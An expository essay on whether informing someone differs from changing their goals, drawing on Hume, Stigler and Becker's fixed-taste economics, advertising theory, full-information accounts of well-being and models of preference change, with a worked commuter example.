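# Informing someone versus changing what they want: two ways to steer another agent's behaviour

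## Beliefs, goals and the two routes to a changed choice

Informing someone and changing what they want are two ways of steering what another agent does. A doctor who tells a smoker what cigarettes do to the lungs relies on the smoker's existing wish to stay alive. A parent who raises a child to care about animals gives the child a new concern. Philosophers, economists and psychologists disagree about how deep this difference goes, and some doubt that it exists. The question also matters outside academia, because most people think it acceptable to inform another adult but are much less sure about changing that adult's goals.

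Nearly everyone in the dispute starts from the same model of choice. An agent, usually a person, has beliefs about what each available action would lead to and preferences among those results. The beliefs and preferences together produce the choice.

### Hume's division of labour

David Hume gave this model its classic defence in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He argued that reasoning alone never moves anyone to act. A merchant adds up his accounts only because he wants to know what sum will pay his debts. Reasoning about causes and effects does not move him either if he cares about neither the cause nor the effect. The impulse to act comes from the prospect of pleasure or pain, and reasoning only directs it. Hume then drew the stronger conclusion that reason cannot resist a passion either. He argued that only a contrary impulse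 can hold back an impulse, and that reason supplies none, which is why he called reason the "slave of the passions".

On Hume's account, facts can remove or create a want if the want depends on a belief. His example is a fruit that he wants because he thinks it delicious. If someone convinces him that he is wrong, the longing stops. The same goes for an action he performs as a means to some good. His willing of it is "only secondary", and he becomes indifferent to it once he discovers that it does not produce the good. He holds that a passion that rests on no belief cannot be mistaken, and that argument cannot change it.

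*A Treatise of Humean Nature* (Sinhababu, 2008) defends a modern version of Hume's view in two theses. The first is that action requires a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, but no other mental state. The second is that reasoning can change a desire only if a desire was already among its premises. If the second thesis is true, nobody can reason another person into a new basic goal from facts alone.

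Many philosophers reject this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) cites John McDowell and T. M. Scanlon for the view that a judgement about what is good can move someone to act without any prior desire. Michael Smith has proposed that a person who believes she would want something if she were rational will tend, for that reason, to start wanting it for its own sake. Such reflection does seem able to produce new desires, but it is harder to say whether they are ever desires for the thing itself. If Smith is right, informing a person can sometimes change her goals, and in those cases the two routes overlap.

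Economists put the same two ingredients into a formula. The expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*), summed over the possible states of the world *s*.

P(*s*) is the probability the agent gives to state *s*, and *u*(*a*, *s*) is how much she values the result of doing *a* in that state. She takes the action with the highest sum of P(*s*)*u*(*a*, *s*) over all states. Her beliefs are all in P and her goals are all in *u*, so in theory informing her changes only P, and changing what she wants changes only *u*.

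### Final and derived preferences

A final preference is a preference for something for its own sake. A derived preference is a preference for an action or thing because of what the agent believes it leads to, so it can change when those beliefs change. (Philosophers also call final preferences "intrinsic" and derived ones "instrumental" or "extrinsic".) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) illustrates the derived kind with toothpaste. Someone who prefers a fluoride brand because she believes fluoride prevents cavities may well abandon it if she stops believing this, even though she still wants healthy teeth. By contrast, someone can grow tired of one mustard and start to like another without learning anything new about either.

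A derived preference can depend on a belief that is not about causes. How much a person wants to win a trip to Florida depends on the weather she expects there, although winning the trip has no effect on the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on desire describes someone who wants to be a tolerant person and therefore wants not to shout at the drunk under his window. Keeping quiet is an instance of tolerance, not a means to it, but he could lose the want if he stopped believing that keeping quiet counts as tolerant. A want can also be only partly derived. A father wants his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would sleep badly otherwise.

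### A commuter with two reasons to take the bus

Suppose a commuter chooses each morning between her car and the bus. She cares about time and about carbon emissions, and she picks the trip with the lower cost, where

cost = minutes + *w* × kilograms of carbon.

The weight *w*, initially 2, is the number of minutes she would give up to avoid emitting one kilogram of carbon. In this example, her final preferences are her dislikes of losing minutes and of emitting carbon, traded off at that rate. Her preference between car and bus is derived. Her utility is the negative of the cost, and because she feels certain about the figures, we don't need to average over possible values.

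The car takes 30 minutes and emits 4 kg, which gives 30 + 2 × 4 = 38. She believes the bus takes 50 minutes, and her share of its emissions is 1 kg, which gives 50 + 2 × 1 = 52. She drives because the car's total is lower.

Now a friend tells her, truthfully, that the bus takes 33 minutes. The bus's total falls to 33 + 2 = 35, below the car's 38, so she switches to the bus, with her *w* still at 2.

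In a second case, there is no friend and she still believes that the bus takes 50 minutes, but something raises her *w* from 2 to 8. It could be a film, new colleagues or a religious conversion; the model does not specify the cause. The car's total is now 30 + 8 × 4 = 62 and the bus's is 50 + 8 × 1 = 58, so she again switches to the bus. (Any *w* above about 6.7 would have this effect.) Someone watching the bus stop would see the same behaviour in both cases.

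Even before the friend spoke, the commuter preferred the bus on the supposition that it took less than 36 minutes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences describes a model by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in which the value an agent places on each complete way the world might be stays fixed. When she accepts a proposition, the preferences she already had conditional on that proposition become her outright preferences. The friend's news had this effect on the commuter. Raising *w* instead changes the conditional preferences themselves. On the supposition that the bus takes 50 minutes, she used to favour the car by 14 points, and now she favours the bus by 4.

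A message can change someone's choice by either route. A commuter might read a report about a flooded village and come away caring more about carbon. She has learned a fact, but if the fact only raised *w*, she would not have chosen the bus given her old goals and the new fact, so this counts as a change of goal. The friend's case counts as informing because the new belief alone changed the choice, while *w* stayed the same.

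### Paying her, or speeding up the bus

Economists have a standard list of ways to influence behaviour. In *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, Kamenica (2019) starts from the premise, which he finds implicit in most of economics, that preferences, technology and information drive what people do. One can therefore offer incentives, such as threats of violence or payments that depend on the action. One can improve the "technology", which means making an action easier; his example is teaching drivers to open the car door with the far hand, so that they turn and see whether a cyclist is coming. Or one can supply information. Kamenica studies Bayesian persuasion, the theory of what a sender should reveal to a receiver who draws the correct conclusions from it.

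All of these can lead the commuter to take the bus. If her employer pays her, for each bus trip, a sum that she values as much as 15 minutes, her total for the bus falls to 52 − 15 = 37, one point below the car's. Or suppose the bus really did take 50 minutes, and the city builds a bus lane that cuts the trip to 33. Once she hears of it, the numbers are the same as in the friend's case, but her earlier belief was correct.

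| What happens | Bus time she believes | *w* | Cost of car | Cost of bus | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 50 | 2 | 38 | 52 | Car |
| A friend corrects her belief | 33 | 2 | 38 | 35 | Bus |
| She comes to care more about carbon | 50 | 8 | 62 | 58 | Bus |
| Her employer pays her per trip | 50 | 2 | 38 | 37 | Bus |
| The city speeds up the bus | 33 | 2 | 38 | 35 | Bus |

The payment changes which action she prefers, but not her final preferences. She now prefers taking the bus to driving, but she liked money before the employer offered it, and she weighs carbon as she always did. If the payment stopped, on these numbers, she would go back to driving. Kamenica writes that incentives change "(induced) preferences over actions". His list doesn't include raising *w*. Under "preferences", it includes only ways of attaching new consequences to actions while leaving the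 agent's final preferences unchanged.

Real incentives can change beliefs as well as goals. Kamenica (2012), in *Behavioral Economics and Psychology of Incentives*, reviews evidence that payment can backfire, for instance when people are paid for helping others or for tasks they already find interesting. Kamenica lists inference among the main causes. A commuter whose employer suddenly offers money for riding the bus might reasonably suspect that something is wrong with the bus, in which case the payment has also changed a belief.

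Economists use the word "persuasion" in a narrow and a wide sense. Kamenica uses it to mean influence through information. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, apply it to any message from someone with a possible interest in changing the receiver's behaviour. They exclude payment and coercion but include the parts of a message that carry no information. The wide sense is more useful here because it covers both the friend with the timetable and the film that raises *w*. DellaVigna and Gentzkow also sort explanations of why messages work into belief-based and preference-based models, which correspond to the two routes in the commuter example.

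One experiment in their survey shows that different routes can look alike in the data. Bertrand and colleagues varied the letters that a South African lender sent to more than 53,000 previous clients. The application rate was 9.1 per cent among clients whose letter had a photograph of a woman and 8.5 per cent among those whose letter had no photograph. It was also 9.1 per cent among clients offered an interest rate of 4.5 per cent and 8.5 per cent among those offered 6.5 per cent. The lower interest rate is an incentive. The photograph changed nothing about the loan, but the application rates alone cannot show whether it made clients want the loan more or think better of the lender.

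### Where the views part

Researchers disagree about whether final preferences change at all. Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues write in *Preference Change* that most models of rational action let preferences change only when beliefs do. A defender of such models could say that the commuter whose *w* went from 2 to 8 had always wanted her neighbours' respect, and has now learned that driving makes them respect her less. In that case her goals stayed the same and someone informed her. Cadilhac and colleagues think such models are not enough for some decisions, because preferences can also change when the agent discovers a possibility she had never considered, or when nobody can specify any change of belief.

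The example also assumes that *w* had a value before anyone asked about it. Many people have never traded minutes against kilograms of carbon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences distinguishes gaps in an agent's preferences that she can fill in only one way, say by thinking harder about what she already cares about, from gaps that she could fill in several ways. If the commuter could fill her gap in several ways, she makes up her *w* while answering the question, and whoever words the question may influence the result. Psychologists call this a constructed preference. It fits neither route well, because there was no settled goal for the friend to serve or for the film to alter.

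The simplest way to infer preferences from choices is to assume that the option an agent takes is at least as good, for that agent, as the ones it passes over. This method gives the same result for the informed commuter and the one with the raised *w*, which is that both prefer the bus to the car. Asking them why they chose the bus would help, though perhaps less than expected. Hume noticed that some desires are so calm that people mistake them for conclusions of reason, so a commuter might sincerely report that the facts had convinced her when her tastes had changed.

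Finally, people disagree about whether the route decides if the influence was fair. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe an old split among students of persuasion. Writers such as Walter Lippmann and John Kenneth Galbraith saw citizens and consumers as easy prey for the powerful, while Anthony Downs and George Stigler regarded even self-interested messages as information that can make markets and politics work better. Supplying beliefs is not always fair, and altering goals is not always manipulation, meaning influence that gets round or weakens a person's reasoning. If the bus really took 50 minutes, a friend could get the commuter onto it by lying about the timetable, and her *w* would stay at 2. She could also sign up for a course on climate change knowing, and hoping, that it will make her care more.

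## The view that tastes stay fixed and influence is information

Someone who believes in fixed tastes will try to explain why the commuter has come to care more about carbon by asking what she learned, what became cheaper for her, or what she got better at. The best-known defence of this approach is *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, by the University of Chicago economists Stigler and Becker (1977). They proposed that tastes neither change capriciously nor differ much between people. Most readers take the Latin maxim (there is no disputing about tastes) to mean that argument has to stop once it reaches a difference in taste. For Stigler and Becker, it means that nobody argues over tastes, just as nobody argues over the Rocky Mountains, because both will still be there next year and are the same for everyone.

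Economists who take this view do so mainly because "her tastes changed" can explain any behaviour, so an economist who accepts it stops looking for other causes. An economist who holds tastes fixed has to find a change in prices or incomes instead, and economic theory limits what effects those can have. For instance, people should buy less of a thing when its price rises, so an explanation based on prices can turn out to be wrong.

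### Basic goods and consumption capital

In the older textbook theory, a household gets its satisfaction directly from what it buys. Stigler and Becker put a stage of production in between. What the household wants are basic goods, which they call "commodities", such as music appreciation or social distinction. It makes these itself out of purchases, time and skill:

U = U(Z₁, …, Zₘ), where Zᵢ = fᵢ(purchases, time, skill, other inputs).

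On this view, a household's tastes are represented by a utility function U over basic goods Z, and this function never changes. Music appreciation is one such good, and the household's preference for concert tickets derives from its final preference for music appreciation.

Music appreciation isn't sold in shops, but it has a "shadow price", which is what a listener's household gives up to make one more unit. That depends on shop prices, the value of her time, and her skill. As her skill grows, the shadow price falls and she makes more, just as she would buy more of something on sale. Stigler and Becker call this kind of skill "consumption capital", and much of it comes from past consumption.

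### How a listener grows fond of music

The Victorian economist Alfred Marshall observed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Marshall treated this as a change in the man's tastes, but Stigler and Becker think they can explain it without assuming that tastes change.

Their mechanism can be illustrated with invented numbers. A woman has ten free hours a week to divide between music and television. An hour of television always gives her one unit of entertainment, Z. An hour of music gives her *S* units of appreciation, M, where *S* is her musical skill. Her taste, U = √M + √Z, stays fixed for life. If she listens to music for *t* hours, U is √(*S* × *t*) + √(10 − *t*), which is highest when *t* = 10*S*/(1 + *S*).

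| Her skill *S* | Hours needed per unit of appreciation | Hours of music she chooses | Appreciation she gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 8 | 32 |

Listening builds skill, so over the years she moves down the table. Her friends see her go from two hours a week to eight and conclude that she has developed a taste for music. In the model, the formula for her taste stays the same, and she listens more because each hour now gives her sixteen times as much appreciation.

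This listener lives week by week. Stigler and Becker's listener also knows that an hour of music now will make later hours more productive, so for her the shadow price of appreciation is

*w*/MP − A,

where *w* is her wage, MP is the extra appreciation she gets from one more hour, and A is the value of the time she will save later. A shrinks towards zero as she gets older, because she has fewer years left in which to use the skill. From this they predict that people will put extra hours into music when young, as an investment, and that the "addiction" may weaken with age. Education also builds the skill, which would explain why educated people listen to more "good" music (meaning, they add, music that educated people like).

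The woman listens for more hours as her skill grows because her demand for appreciation is elastic, meaning that she wants much more of it when it takes less time to get. A listener who soon has enough appreciation would instead use her skill to spend fewer hours listening.

### Heroin, habits and fashions

Stigler and Becker reverse one sign for heroin. The basic good is euphoria, and past euphoria reduces the capital for making more. Suppose a user has ten units of money, each unit spent on heroin yields *S* units of euphoria, and his fixed tastes are given by the utility function −1/(euphoria) − 1/(spending on everything else). He then spends 10/(1 + √*S*) on heroin. As past use lowers *S* from 4 to 0.25, his spending doubles from 3.3 to 6.7, while his euphoria drops from about 13 to under 2.

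His demand is inelastic, meaning that he cuts back by a smaller factor than the price rises. A unit of euphoria now costs him sixteen times as much, and he gets an eighth of what he had. Stigler and Becker conclude that inelastic demand causes the addiction, the reverse of the usual view. They also expect that taxing the drug or imprisoning dealers would reduce addicts' use only slightly and would mainly take resources from addicts.

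They add that a heroin user who accurately foresaw the consequences is better off than if someone had stopped him. That follows from the model, because U measures how well off he is and, by assumption, heroin cannot change U. But heroin acts on the nervous system, where people's wants presumably reside, so there is an ordinary causal reason to think it changes those wants.

The treatment of habit is more convincing. Finding things out takes effort, so it's often easier to repeat a past choice than to decide afresh. When the world changes permanently, the old adapt less than the young because they have more skills suited to the old world and fewer years to benefit from new ones. This explanation doesn't assume that the young have more flexible tastes. Stigler and Becker explain fashion by saying that people want social distinction, which last year's coat no longer gives them. That would explain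 why fashion affects clothes, which other people see and which wear out quickly, but not car pistons.

### Advertising as knowledge, and then as a good

Stigler and Becker thought advertising was perhaps the most important case that people explain by a change in tastes. They argue instead that a good's value to a consumer depends on what she knows about it. Someone who can't tell whether berries are poisonous, for example, can't treat them as food. In their model, an advertisement raises the amount of a basic good, such as prestige, that the consumer believes she gets from each purchase. If she thinks a $60 pair of shoes supplies two units of prestige, each unit costs her $30. If an advertisement convinces her that the shoes supply three units, the price of a unit falls to $20 and she may buy more.

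She may be wrong about the shoes. Stigler and Becker say that the knowledge can be "real or fancied", so a misleading advertisement works the same way as an honest one. In this theory, "information" therefore covers anything that changes a belief, including a friend's lie about the bus timetable.

Stigler and Becker's theory makes different predictions about advertising from the conventional analysis, in which firms in perfectly competitive markets have no reason to advertise because consumers already know that their products are the same. Under their theory, these firms can have a reason to advertise, and it may be stronger the more competition they face. A jeweller, for example, competes with other sources of prestige, such as cars, furs and parties. She can therefore supply more prestige without lowering its price much, so she keeps most of the value her advertising adds.

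Many advertisements, though, give almost no information about the product. Becker and Murphy (1993), in *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*, treat such an advertisement as a good in its own right and a complement to the product. Two goods are complements if having more of one makes a person want more of the other. Murphy's example, in Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes*, is films and popcorn. Going to the cinema makes people want popcorn, but nobody says it has changed their tastes. Similarly, a person might value a pair of shoes at $50 without the advertisement and at $80 with it. The advertisement raises the value of the shoes to her without changing her preferences over shoes and advertisements together.

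Becker and Murphy call an advertisement a good if people would pay to see it, and a bad if they would have to be paid to see it. They think many television and radio advertisements are bads, and that the programme compensates viewers for sitting through them. An advertisement can make viewers anxious or envious and still sell the product, much as divorce and unemployment lead people to drink more.

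The economist John Quiggin thinks that Becker and Murphy concede most of what John Kenneth Galbraith had said about advertisers manufacturing demand. In *becker and murphy on advertising* (2006), he points out that their model assumes fully informed consumers, so its advertisements cannot inform anyone. In the model, an advertisement that makes people unhappy with what they already own is as good a complement to the advertised product as one that pleases them. He calls billboards an "unmitigated bad", because people who wanted to look at them would pay to do so, as they do for films.

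Quiggin's first point matters most for the dispute over influence. The advertisement changed a belief in the 1977 account, but in the 1993 account it changes neither beliefs nor tastes, and the consumer still buys the shoes. Becker and Murphy keep tastes fixed by giving up the idea that influence is information. Their envy-inducing advertisement is closer to the employer's payment to the commuter for taking the bus, because it changes what the consumer gets from her choice.

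### Bradley on the price of redescription

*Virtue Non Est Disputandum?* (Dabbs, 2021) extends the approach to virtue, which it models as a form of human capital and not as a taste. The approach also works for the commuter. Suppose that a film raised *w*, the weight she puts on a kilogram of carbon, from 2 to 8. Becker and Murphy could say that she has always had a fixed preference in which carbon weighs 2 if she hasn't seen the film and 8 if she has. But being able to write down such a preference shows very little, because one could do so for almost any cause of almost any change.

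The philosopher Richard Bradley (2008), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, examines how much preference change can be explained by changes in belief alone. He compares three models that differ in what they hold fixed. In classical conditioning, only the agent's information changes, as when the friend corrects the commuter about the bus. Jeffrey conditioning also lets her prior beliefs change, so she might change her mind about how rain affects the traffic without learning any particular fact. Both models hold her fundamental desires fixed. Generalised conditioning lets those change as well, so it can describe the rise in *w* without appealing to a change in beliefs.

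To fit the rise in *w* into one of the narrower models, we have to assume that she learned something from the film, such as that her neighbours respect her less for driving. That could be true, but nobody has observed it. In the 2009 journal version, Bradley argues that such assumptions may be as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace, and no better constrained by evidence. Franz Dietrich and Christian List also object, in *Where Do Preferences Come From?* (2013), that the theory keeps its account of tastes simple only by attributing to the agent beliefs and preferences about many more things, which makes her implausibly complicated.

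A further, formal constraint is that the agent cannot predict which way ideal learning will change her mind. If the commuter gives a probability of 0.2 to the claim that people respect her less for driving, but is sure that the film will leave her at 0.8 whatever it contains, she should be at 0.8 already. So if she says, "I know this film will make me care more about carbon, as it did all my friends", she isn't describing ideal learning. Stigler and Becker can explain some predictable changes as growing skill, as with music, but it's hard to say what skill a film about floods would give her.

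Dietrich and List (2011), in *A model of non-informational preference change*, call the fixed-taste model elegant and parsimonious but say that it leaves out preference changes that come from experience rather than from learning facts. In their alternative, each option has many features, and only some of them motivate the agent at a given time. The film could make carbon one of the motivating features.

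### Fixed tastes as a rule of method

Stigler and Becker anticipated much of this. They wrote that their thesis can't be proved directly and that economists should judge it by its "analytical productivities", or how much it helps them explain. They thought economists had used changing tastes as a "convenient crutch" when their analysis bogged down. They also admitted that they couldn't say why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart. Taken this way, fixed taste is a rule for research, under which economists keep looking for an explanation in prices, incomes or skills, and a few awkward cases don't refute it.

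*Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026) also treats the principle as a matter of method. In its account, a consumer learns what she values from experience, so holding her tastes fixed means assuming that this learning has settled. That is fair if her surroundings have stayed the same for long enough. According to a historical appendix in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), economists also made the assumption for practical reasons, because they regarded preference change as outside their subject and mathematically counterproductive to model, though many also believed that preferences don't change.

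This is the best reply to Bradley, and the rule seems right as advice to economists. Without it, they might never have noticed how much skill or social distinction can explain. But reading the rule as advice also weakens the view, because an economist could follow it, look for a belief or price behind the rise in *w*, and find none. So the rule can't support the claim that the film-maker only informed the commuter.

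### What she would want if she knew the facts

Some moral philosophers and welfare economists hold a related view about what is good for people. They say that a person really wants what she would want if she were well informed. If that is right, giving her the facts helps her get what she really wants, even when the facts change what she asks for.

John Harsanyi, in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which show in her behaviour, from her true preferences. Her true preferences are those she would have if she had all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a fit state of mind to choose. James Griffin, in *Well-Being* (1986), required that desires come from appreciating the nature of their object, which takes more than knowing a list of facts about it.

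Richard Brandt gives the most psychological version of this view in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person brings the relevant facts to mind vividly, repeatedly and at the right moments, without praise or pressure from anyone. Brandt thought people acquire many desires by conditioning. A man bitten by one dog may come to dislike all dogs, and he might lose the dislike by often thinking about how most dogs differ from the one that bit him. His dislike may not rest on any belief that dogs bite. If so, facts would have removed a final aversion, which Hume and Stigler and Becker say they cannot do, though Brandt shares their confidence in information.

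All three suggest roughly the same test, which is whether the commuter would still make her choice if she knew the facts. Choosing the car fails this test if she drives only because she thinks the bus is slower than it is, and choosing the bus fails if a friend persuaded her to take it by lying about the timetable.

The test is less helpful when *w* changes. Suppose the bus takes 50 minutes and she knows it. She drives with *w* at 2 and takes the bus with *w* at 8, and both choices pass the test. To rank the two weights, we have to ask whether she would keep each one after reflecting on the facts. Brandt would call a weight of 8 rational if the film showed real floods and she still weighs carbon at 8 after thinking them over many times, but not if the music moved her and the effect fades as she reflects.

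### Whether the informed person is still her

The test also assumes that a person can take in the facts and remain someone whose preferences settle what is good for her. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubts that this is possible when she is choosing between whole lives. To compare them, she would need to know what each is like from the inside. But part of the experience of living in a closed religious community may be knowing no other way of life, and someone who has already experienced many other lives can't find out what that is like. Sobel considers letting her live each life, forget it, and remember them all at the end, but he doubts that her preferences after such a strange process would have any special authority.

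Connie Rosati argues in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that some lives make sense only to a person with a certain temperament. Anyone able to appreciate all such lives would therefore need traits that the actual person lacks, and might have to lose some that she has. The actual person could then reasonably ask why this other person's preferences should count as hers.

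Peter Railton's *Facts and Values* (1986) gives defenders a partial answer by asking what the informed self would want her uninformed self to want. That helps when the two have different needs, such as when only the uninformed self needs a map. It doesn't meet Rosati's objection, which is about who the informed self has become. A better reply is to require only the facts that bear on the choice. Learning how long the bus takes doesn't change the commuter. But entering a convent is what philosophers would call a transformative experience, and the facts that matter most to a woman considering it may be ones she can learn only by living there and changing.

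If tastes were fixed and the same for everyone, this problem would disappear. We could use the same U to rate life inside and outside the convent, and a nun's love of prayer would be a skill like the listener's. But this works only if fixed tastes are a fact about people, and in their best defence of fixed tastes, Stigler and Becker treat them as a rule for economists.

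## The view that goals themselves change

People's final preferences may still change if fixed taste is only a research rule, and in some everyday cases they seem to. Cadilhac and colleagues describe a smoker who decides that she cares more about a healthy life, free of nagging friends, than about cigarettes. At first she still craves them. After months without smoking, the craving turns into an aversion, and she prefers not to smoke, whatever her friends say. Cadilhac and colleagues point out that she didn't reason her way to this new preference, and that none of her beliefs had changed.

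Stigler and Becker could answer that months without nicotine have changed what a cigarette does for the smoker, while her tastes stayed the same. That reply may defend the claim that tastes are fixed, but nobody has informed her of anything.

*A model of non-informational preference change* adds the examples of a businessman who survives a plane crash and then devotes his life to charity, and a person who loses their racist preferences after bonding with a new neighbour. Both presumably learned something, but the businessman already knew that he would die one day and that charities needed money, so it's hard to name a fact that would explain his change.

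### When a property starts to matter

The most developed formal account of such changes is Dietrich and List's, in which only some features of the options motivate the agent at a given time. In *Where Do Preferences Come From?*, Dietrich and List treat these features as properties that each option has or lacks, and call the set of those that currently motivate her a "motivational state", *M*. She also has a "weighing relation", which ranks combinations of properties. Her preferences follow from the two together:

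she likes *x* at least as much as *y* in state *M* exactly when {properties in *M* that *x* has} ranks at least as high as {properties in *M* that *y* has}.

Their example, simplified here, is a choice between two cakes. The chocolate cake is sweet but unhealthy, and the oat cake is healthy but not sweet. The eater's weighing relation ranks "sweet and healthy" first, then "healthy", then "sweet", then neither.

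| What motivates her | What counts for the chocolate cake | What counts for the oat cake | Preference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sweetness only | Sweet | Nothing | Chocolate |
| Sweetness and health | Sweet | Healthy | Oat |
| Health only | Nothing | Healthy | Oat |
| Neither | Nothing | Nothing | Indifferent |

Suppose she starts in the first row, and then an attack of gallstones makes health matter to her. She moves to the second or third row and picks the oat cake. She knew all along which cake was healthy, and her weighing relation is the same as before.

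Two conditions keep the theory from allowing just any change. The agent must be indifferent between options that share all the properties that motivate her. And if a further property starts to motivate her, her preference between two options that both lack it must stay as it was. Dietrich and List prove that an agent meets both conditions exactly when a single weighing relation produces her preferences in every motivational state. (The proof assumes that if two motivational states are possible for her, so is the state made up of what they share.)

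Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, call the properties that move an agent her motivating reasons, and distinguish them from normative reasons, which ought to move her. A reckless driver may know that he endangers other people but not care. The danger is a normative reason for him to slow down, but it doesn't motivate him, so telling him about it again may not change how he drives.

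The commuter from the earlier sections is a harder case, because she already cared about carbon before the film raised *w* from 2 to 8. In *A model of non-informational preference change*, an option's utility is the sum of its values on the dimensions that currently motivate the agent, and those values never change. A dimension can start or stop counting, but it can't count for four times as much. To describe the film's effect, we have to split her concern in two. Perhaps she always disliked pollution, at 2 minutes per kilogram, and the film made her care about flooded villages as well, at 6 minutes per kilogram, for a total of 8. But nobody has observed the second concern, so Bradley's complaint about invented beliefs applies here too.

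Dietrich and List answer a similar worry by saying that their theory can be tested once someone specifies which situations bring out which properties. Even the weak assumption that at most three properties can motivate a person at once is testable. It implies that she can sort her options into at most eight ranks (2³), so a ninth would refute it.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, raises a different problem. Suppose someone prefers coffee to tea because of the taste, and the coffee happens to come in a red cup and the tea in a blue one. A model in which only the colour of the cup motivates her predicts the same choice. Schwarz argues that Dietrich and List give no informative account of what makes a property motivating. This seems right, and it limits how much the theory explains, but it doesn't show that every new preference must result from a new belief.

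### Why not call it news?

Dietrich and List give several reasons why economists can't, in general, redescribe these changes as learning by supposing that the options were gambles and the agent found out more about the odds. The best concerns a man fighting alcoholism, who stays out of a bar because he expects the attractions of wine to reverse his preference against drinking once he is inside. If going in would only inform him, he would have no reason to stay out, because free information can't make an ideal reasoner's choice worse on average by his own current goals. Staying out makes sense if he expects going in to change what he wants.

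People can switch back and forth between two preferences as their surroundings change, whereas possibilities ruled out by learning stay ruled out unless the person forgets what she learned. Someone who grows rich may stop caring about the features of a policy that affect the poor, even though she remembers everything she knew about poverty.

Some of their cases are weaker. Dietrich and List argue that everyone already knew large cars burned a lot of fuel, and that buyers turned away from them when they began to care about energy use. But fuel prices were also rising, and Dietrich and List only presume that a change of preference would remain after accounting for this. Cadilhac and colleagues describe a woman who prefers fish to soup until she tastes a delicious soup and discovers turmeric, a spice she had never heard of. They say that ordinary updating can't describe this change, because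 she could not have had a prior view about a spice she didn't know existed. But she may have found out what she had always been disposed to like.

Politicians use this route when they change which issue dominates an election. The political scientist William Riker argued that a skilled politician can win by getting voters to judge the same proposals on a different dimension. A voter who agrees with one party on taxes and with the other on religion may switch sides when religion becomes the main issue, even if she has known both parties' positions for years.

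Dietrich and List make a large concession by allowing that we could treat the weighing relation as a fixed preference over options *as the agent sees them*. Someone who regards a latte and a flat white as the same drink is indifferent between them, but if she later notices a difference, the same underlying preference may lead her to favour one. On this reading, the cake-eater's deepest preferences never changed, and Dietrich and List leave it to psychologists to choose between the readings. The concession helps Stigler and Becker defend fixed tastes, but it doesn't help them explain the change by new information, because the eater could have recited every relevant fact before her illness. And a person who begins to care about strangers for their own sake has a new final preference in the ordinary sense, even if she was always disposed to weigh their welfare in a certain way if it ever came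 to matter to her.

### What to keep and what to give up

Logicians who model changes of preference have found it hard to separate them from changes of belief. Jérôme Lang and Leendert van der Torre, in *From Belief Change to Preference Change* (2008), argue that one can usually describe how beliefs change without mentioning preferences, but not how preferences change without mentioning beliefs. What an agent observes or hears from others mostly affects her beliefs first, and her preferences change as a result.

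In one of their examples, a diner wants to eat sushi and then learns that the fish is old. Both before and after the news, she ranks eating fresh sushi above not eating, and not eating above eating old sushi. But the news reverses her preference for eating over not eating, because she now pictures the old fish when she thinks of eating. If the model includes freshness, her basic ranking stays the same, but if its only options are eating and not eating, her basic ranking has changed. So the same event can count as a change of belief or of preference, depending on how finely the modeller describes the world.

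They make a similar point about Alice, who is looking for a flat and cares more about price than quality until she wins ten million dollars. A modeller who counts Alice as part of the world will say the world changed, while one who doesn't may say her tastes changed.

Lang and van der Torre then ask which rules such changes should obey. One is that if she wants something and learns that it is true, she should still want it. Another is that learning something she already took for granted should not change her preferences. Each rule holds only under certain assumptions about how she revises her beliefs. Under the second rule, a model that works only through belief can't explain why *w* rose if the commuter already took it for granted that floods were destroying villages and the film told her nothing else.

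Later models start from the new preference and ask what else has to change. Adrian Haret and Johannes Wallner, in *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences* (2022), imagine a streaming service that has a user down as preferring an arthouse film to a biopic and the biopic to a comedy. The user then says that she likes the comedy better than the arthouse film. Three complete orders fit this statement:

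- Comedy, arthouse film, biopic, which reverses two of the three original comparisons.
- Biopic, comedy, arthouse film, which also reverses two.
- Comedy, biopic, arthouse film, which reverses all three.

Haret and Wallner want to preserve as much of the old order as possible, which rules out the last. To choose between the other two, the service needs information about which old comparison the user would be more reluctant to give up, the arthouse film over the biopic or the biopic over the comedy. They prove that a set of axioms for revising an order corresponds to a method that ranks neighbouring comparisons by this reluctance and keeps as many as it can.

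The axioms don't specify where the new preference came from. The calculation is the same whether the user changed her mind about comedies or the service guessed wrong about a taste she always had. Haret and Wallner apply the same method to a person whose moral commitments conflict with her inclinations, so it covers both correcting a belief about someone's goals and changing the goals themselves.

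### Vampires and music students

L. A. Paul (2014), in her talk *The Transformative Experience*, asks the listener to imagine having one chance to become a vampire who drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. All the listener's friends and relatives have already converted. They say it is wonderful, but they now have vampires' preferences. In Paul (2019), *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, one of these friends admits that he was unsure at first.

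Paul distinguishes between learning what such an experience is like and having it change what one cares about. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the first with durian, whose taste nobody can learn from hearing that it smells of dead rats. Someone who tries durian may discover that she was always going to like it, so her tastes need not have changed. The second matters more here because it includes changes to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* calls "core preferences" and life goals. For many people, becoming a parent does both, which makes it difficult to prove from such a case that the change of goals was separate from the discovery. The discovery alone doesn't seem enough to change someone's goals, though, since she could learn exactly what it is like to be a vampire and be horrified.

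Paul concludes that if a woman can't know what parenthood will be like for her, and parenthood may change the preferences she would use to rate it, she can't work out its expected utility in the usual way. Paul suggests that she ask instead whether she wants to discover who she would become.

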